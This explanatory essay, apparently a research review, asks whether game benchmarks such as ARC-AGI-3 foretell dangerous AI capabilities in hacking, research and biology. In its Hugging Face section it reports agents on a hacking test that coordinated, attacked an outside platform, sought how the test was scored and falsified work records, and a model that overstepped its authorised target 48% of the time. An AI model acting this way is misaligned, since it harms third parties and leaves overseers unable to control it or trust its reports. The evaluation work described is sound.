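*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Yu and Li, 2026) found that rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach a model to play these games. When the model was also rewarded for reading other players correctly and influencing them, it played better, and people rated its behaviour as more persuasive. Persuasion is relevant to harmful manipulation, one of the risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but these ratings concern behaviour learned in games and don't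 show whether the model could manipulate someone in an ordinary conversation.

GlyphBench's software results are the closest evidence on hacking and automated research, since both depend on working with code. The game-trained model showed no clear improvement, and the intervals make a gain of more than about three points unlikely on either test. This is reassuring only for a small model after a short training run. The original model solved fewer than one task in ten, so it may have lacked the programming knowledge needed to benefit from better reasoning. A model that already programs well might gain more. Testing this would require training a stronger model on games and running a hacking evaluation before and after, with a copy trained on mathematics for comparison.

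## Game scores compared with dangerous-capability results in 2026

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on games and then tested it for dangerous capabilities, so most of the evidence for a link comes from timing. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect during 2026, and over the same months several organisations tested leading models directly for hacking and research ability. To serve as a warning, game scores should rise before dangerous capabilities appear, or at least at the same time.

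For each date, the table shows the best score ARC Prize had published by then on the benchmark's semi-private games. Where there are two figures, the second comes from the harness that keeps a model's private reasoning.

| 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score | Direct evidence on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| February | Not yet released | Help from AI models made no significant difference to 153 novices doing core biology tasks |
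| April | 0.50% | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability |
| July 8–13 | 7.8% | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September | 62.7%, 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test |
| November | 81.2%, 100% | Public models had even odds on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours |

The restrictions on Mythos came almost five months before Astra nearly solved the games.

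### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Some critics suspected that the model's cyber capabilities were exaggerated, so Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked separately at the two skills an attacker needs, finding a weakness in software and developing a way to exploit it.

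For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. Four of them show the range:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of a real past flaw (1,507 flaws) |
| ExploitGym | Use a described flaw to run its own code on the target (898 flaws) |
| ExploitBench | Gain up to 16 levels of control over part of a web browser (41 flaws) |
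| Cyber ranges | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network |

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the cyber ranges in the table, also reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

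The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a code library that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them.

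The April row of the table compares two different models, because the score of 0.50% belongs to Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison. Its hacking results were about three months ahead of the trend and close to those of an early version of Mythos, yet it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Taking that score as a sign that the model was harmless would have been a serious mistake. Gary Marcus, who doubts that Mythos is generally intelligent, makes the broader point in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI can cause harm without being AGI.

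### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

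Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. They came to believe that Hugging Face had information that would help them understand how the test was scored. Learning how it was scored seems to have been their main motive, more than stealing the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Over about five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall course of events.

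GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. Its ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8% came out on July 9, when the agents were already communicating. OpenAI also used an unreleased model that it describes as highly persistent. The 7.8% score is only for Sol and may understate how well the other model could do in a game.

Accurate scores for each agent would still have missed part of the danger. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that gave the group information. ARC-AGI-3 tests one agent at a time, in a game with no partners.

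Game scores also don't measure what a model is inclined to do. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and Astra 0% of the time. Between July and September, the best game score rose enormously while the rate of overstepping in this test fell to zero. Astra is better at hacking than Sol but, on this evidence, less likely to attack a third party without instructions. The test doesn't measure the risk of a person deliberately misusing Astra.

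### Time horizons and automated research

Automated AI research is harder to test than hacking, because much of it takes weeks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Skilled people attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve has this form:

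$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(H/t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $H$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with $H = 8$ hours and $\beta = 1$ has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, 88% for a two-hour task and 12% for a 32-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability is about three hours.

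The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes an eight-hour task much faster than a person would. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the time horizons of the strongest models. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR introduced longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best models of March 2025. The horizon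 was doubling every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the newer set of tasks are estimates.

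Real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those tasks with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the time horizon on work that employees assigned was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

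Models are particularly weak at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

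AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The central estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

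ARC-AGI-3 scores would give a misleading picture of dangerous capabilities. By November, the best models with the more generous harness scored close to the maximum on the games, but they still could not design an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Assessing biological-weapons risk often means measuring what a person can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of this with 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

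This is reassuring about those models, though a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. It is much less informative about the models of late 2026. The trial's results also can't be compared directly with ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the benchmark came out after the trial.

The trial does show that a model's good answers may not lead to results in the laboratory. The participant has to ask the right question, understand the reply and carry it out by hand, and a game score measures none of these steps. A developer also couldn't tell from a single score whether to worry about hacking or biology, which need different safeguards.

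### Reading the scores as a warning

If a developer had decided to begin testing for dangerous capabilities as soon as any model scored 50% on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, it would have started in September, almost five months after the announcement of Mythos and nearly eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem. A threshold of 0.4% would have flagged GPT-5.5, but also StochasticGoose, a small network that scored 12.58% in the 2025 preview and could not hack a computer. Neither could Agent57, which beat the human reference on all 57 Atari games, or DeepMind's XLand agent, which scored in nearly every generated game it met. High game scores were therefore an unreliable sign of danger years before it became clear that low scores don't rule it out.

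Restricting the rule to large language models removes most of the false alarms, since these models can at least program. It does not reduce the missed warnings, but there are two replies to that objection.

Poor elicitation partly hid how good the models of spring 2026 were at games. A Duke University team's agent, built around Opus 4.6, scored 50.2% on the public games in March, though its harness contributed to that score. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a more ordinary harness, with memory and code tools, that scored 5.2% on the same games in May.

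The hacking tests also gave models more tokens or more attempts than the game tests did. AISI's runs on simulated networks used up to 100 million tokens each, and OpenAI counted a success on its own simulated networks if any of 16 attempts worked. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass a 16-attempt test 81% of the time. Some of the gap between hacking and game scores in spring therefore reflects the extra tokens and attempts.

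If this reply is right, the idea that hacking and game-playing draw on related abilities remains plausible, because the spring results no longer show a model that was skilled at hacking but hopeless at games. The published scores are still a poor safety check, because a developer has to act on the score it has, and in April that score was below 1%. If getting the true figure takes months of work on a harness, the developer will be warned too late.

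The other reply is that game scores and hacking scores rose within months of each other, so the games were a slightly late signal but still of some use. OpenAI reported Astra's scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench in the same announcement.

However, any two scores that both rise over a year will appear related, and these two probably have a common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by RL. Games and hacking tests can be checked and trained on in the same way. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify. Better training on checkable tasks could thus raise both scores without either skill producing the other, as with the general factor behind other benchmarks.

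A better test would be whether a model that is ahead of the trend in hacking is also ahead in games. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead in hacking, but it scored no higher on ARC-AGI-3 than Opus 4.6, which had been tested at least a month earlier. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and the scores were too close to zero to separate the models well. By November, scores were too high to do so, with the leading models all above 97% with their reasoning kept. The benchmark could therefore have distinguished a dangerous model from a merely good one only in the few months in between, or with the standard harness.

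### What the games test and what they leave out

According to ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test exploring, working out how the surroundings behave, finding an unstated goal, and planning how to reach it. These abilities all matter outside games. An attacker on an unfamiliar network has to discover what is there and what each action does, and so does a researcher whose program fails for no obvious reason. The best score on the standard harness rose from 7.8% in early July to 62.7% in September, and this rise is therefore a reason for concern, even though it came late.

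The rest of what an attacker or a researcher needs is mostly missing:

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Attacking a real system | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What nearly everyone knows | Programming, networks and known flaws | Years of specialist literature |
| Tools | A few keys and a click | Any software the attacker can run or write | Code, data and large computers |
| Other people | None | Defenders who may notice and respond | Colleagues, rivals and reviewers |
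| Effects of an action | Always the same | Can change as the system changes | Vary from one experiment to the next |
| Success | The game shows it | Usually clear once it happens | Often a matter of judgement |

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test models while "avoiding language and external knowledge" (Chollet, 2026). This makes it a better test of intelligence as Chollet defines it, but a worse test of dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.5 probably owed much of its hacking skill to what it had learned about software in training, and it could not use that knowledge in ARC-AGI-3.

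The table also suggests that game scores should be a better guide to hacking ability than to research ability, because a hacking task has a clear end. METR's results fit this, since models did well on checkable tasks and poorly on tasks that need judgement. But nobody has yet tested the idea by comparing the same models on games, hacking and research.

### Deception in social games

Games with hidden roles seem closer to a dangerous capability than mazes do, because a player wins by deceiving others. A model that lies well in such a game might also be able to mislead its developers.

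There is still little evidence that a model's win rate as a secret traitor predicts how often, or how well, it deceives outside the game. The Qwen3 models trained on hidden-role games shifted from outright lies towards evasion on a separate honesty test, but this does not establish such a link. To test for one, researchers would have to rank many models on both measures and then control for general ability, as Shadarevian and colleagues did for strategy games.

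Even a strong correlation between game scores and dangerous-capability results would be hard to interpret. The rules of these games permit lying, so a model that lies well in them may be honest everywhere else, and one that lies poorly may still deceive people readily when it has a reason to.

The Hugging Face agents had such a reason, because they wanted a passing score and had tasks they could not honestly complete. They were taking a hacking test, with no instruction to deceive anyone. They believed that the test's scorer would read the records of their work, and many researched ways to alter those records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Putting a model under that kind of pressure is a more direct test than asking it to play a traitor.

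### Games in developers' risk decisions

Leading developers do not appear to use game scores to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds by what a model could do, or help people do, outside games. Astra could therefore have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity whatever its score on ARC-AGI-3.

Game scores could influence developers indirectly, through indexes that average many benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes how Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index for the Mythos model card, the document that reports the model's test results. The estimate that research at Anthropic has sped up also relies on progress on such an index. A game benchmark in an index can shift the result slightly, but a developer would be acting on the average rather than the game score.

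Game tests have practical advantages. ARC Prize's best run with Astra cost about $19,000, and ARC Prize can publish replays without giving anyone instructions for an attack. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to test a model's time horizon. Evaluators could therefore run the slower tests earlier when a game score jumps suddenly, as long as they never skip those tests because of a low score.

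ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A benchmark for self-improvement would measure one of the dangerous capabilities directly, and it might no longer consist of games.
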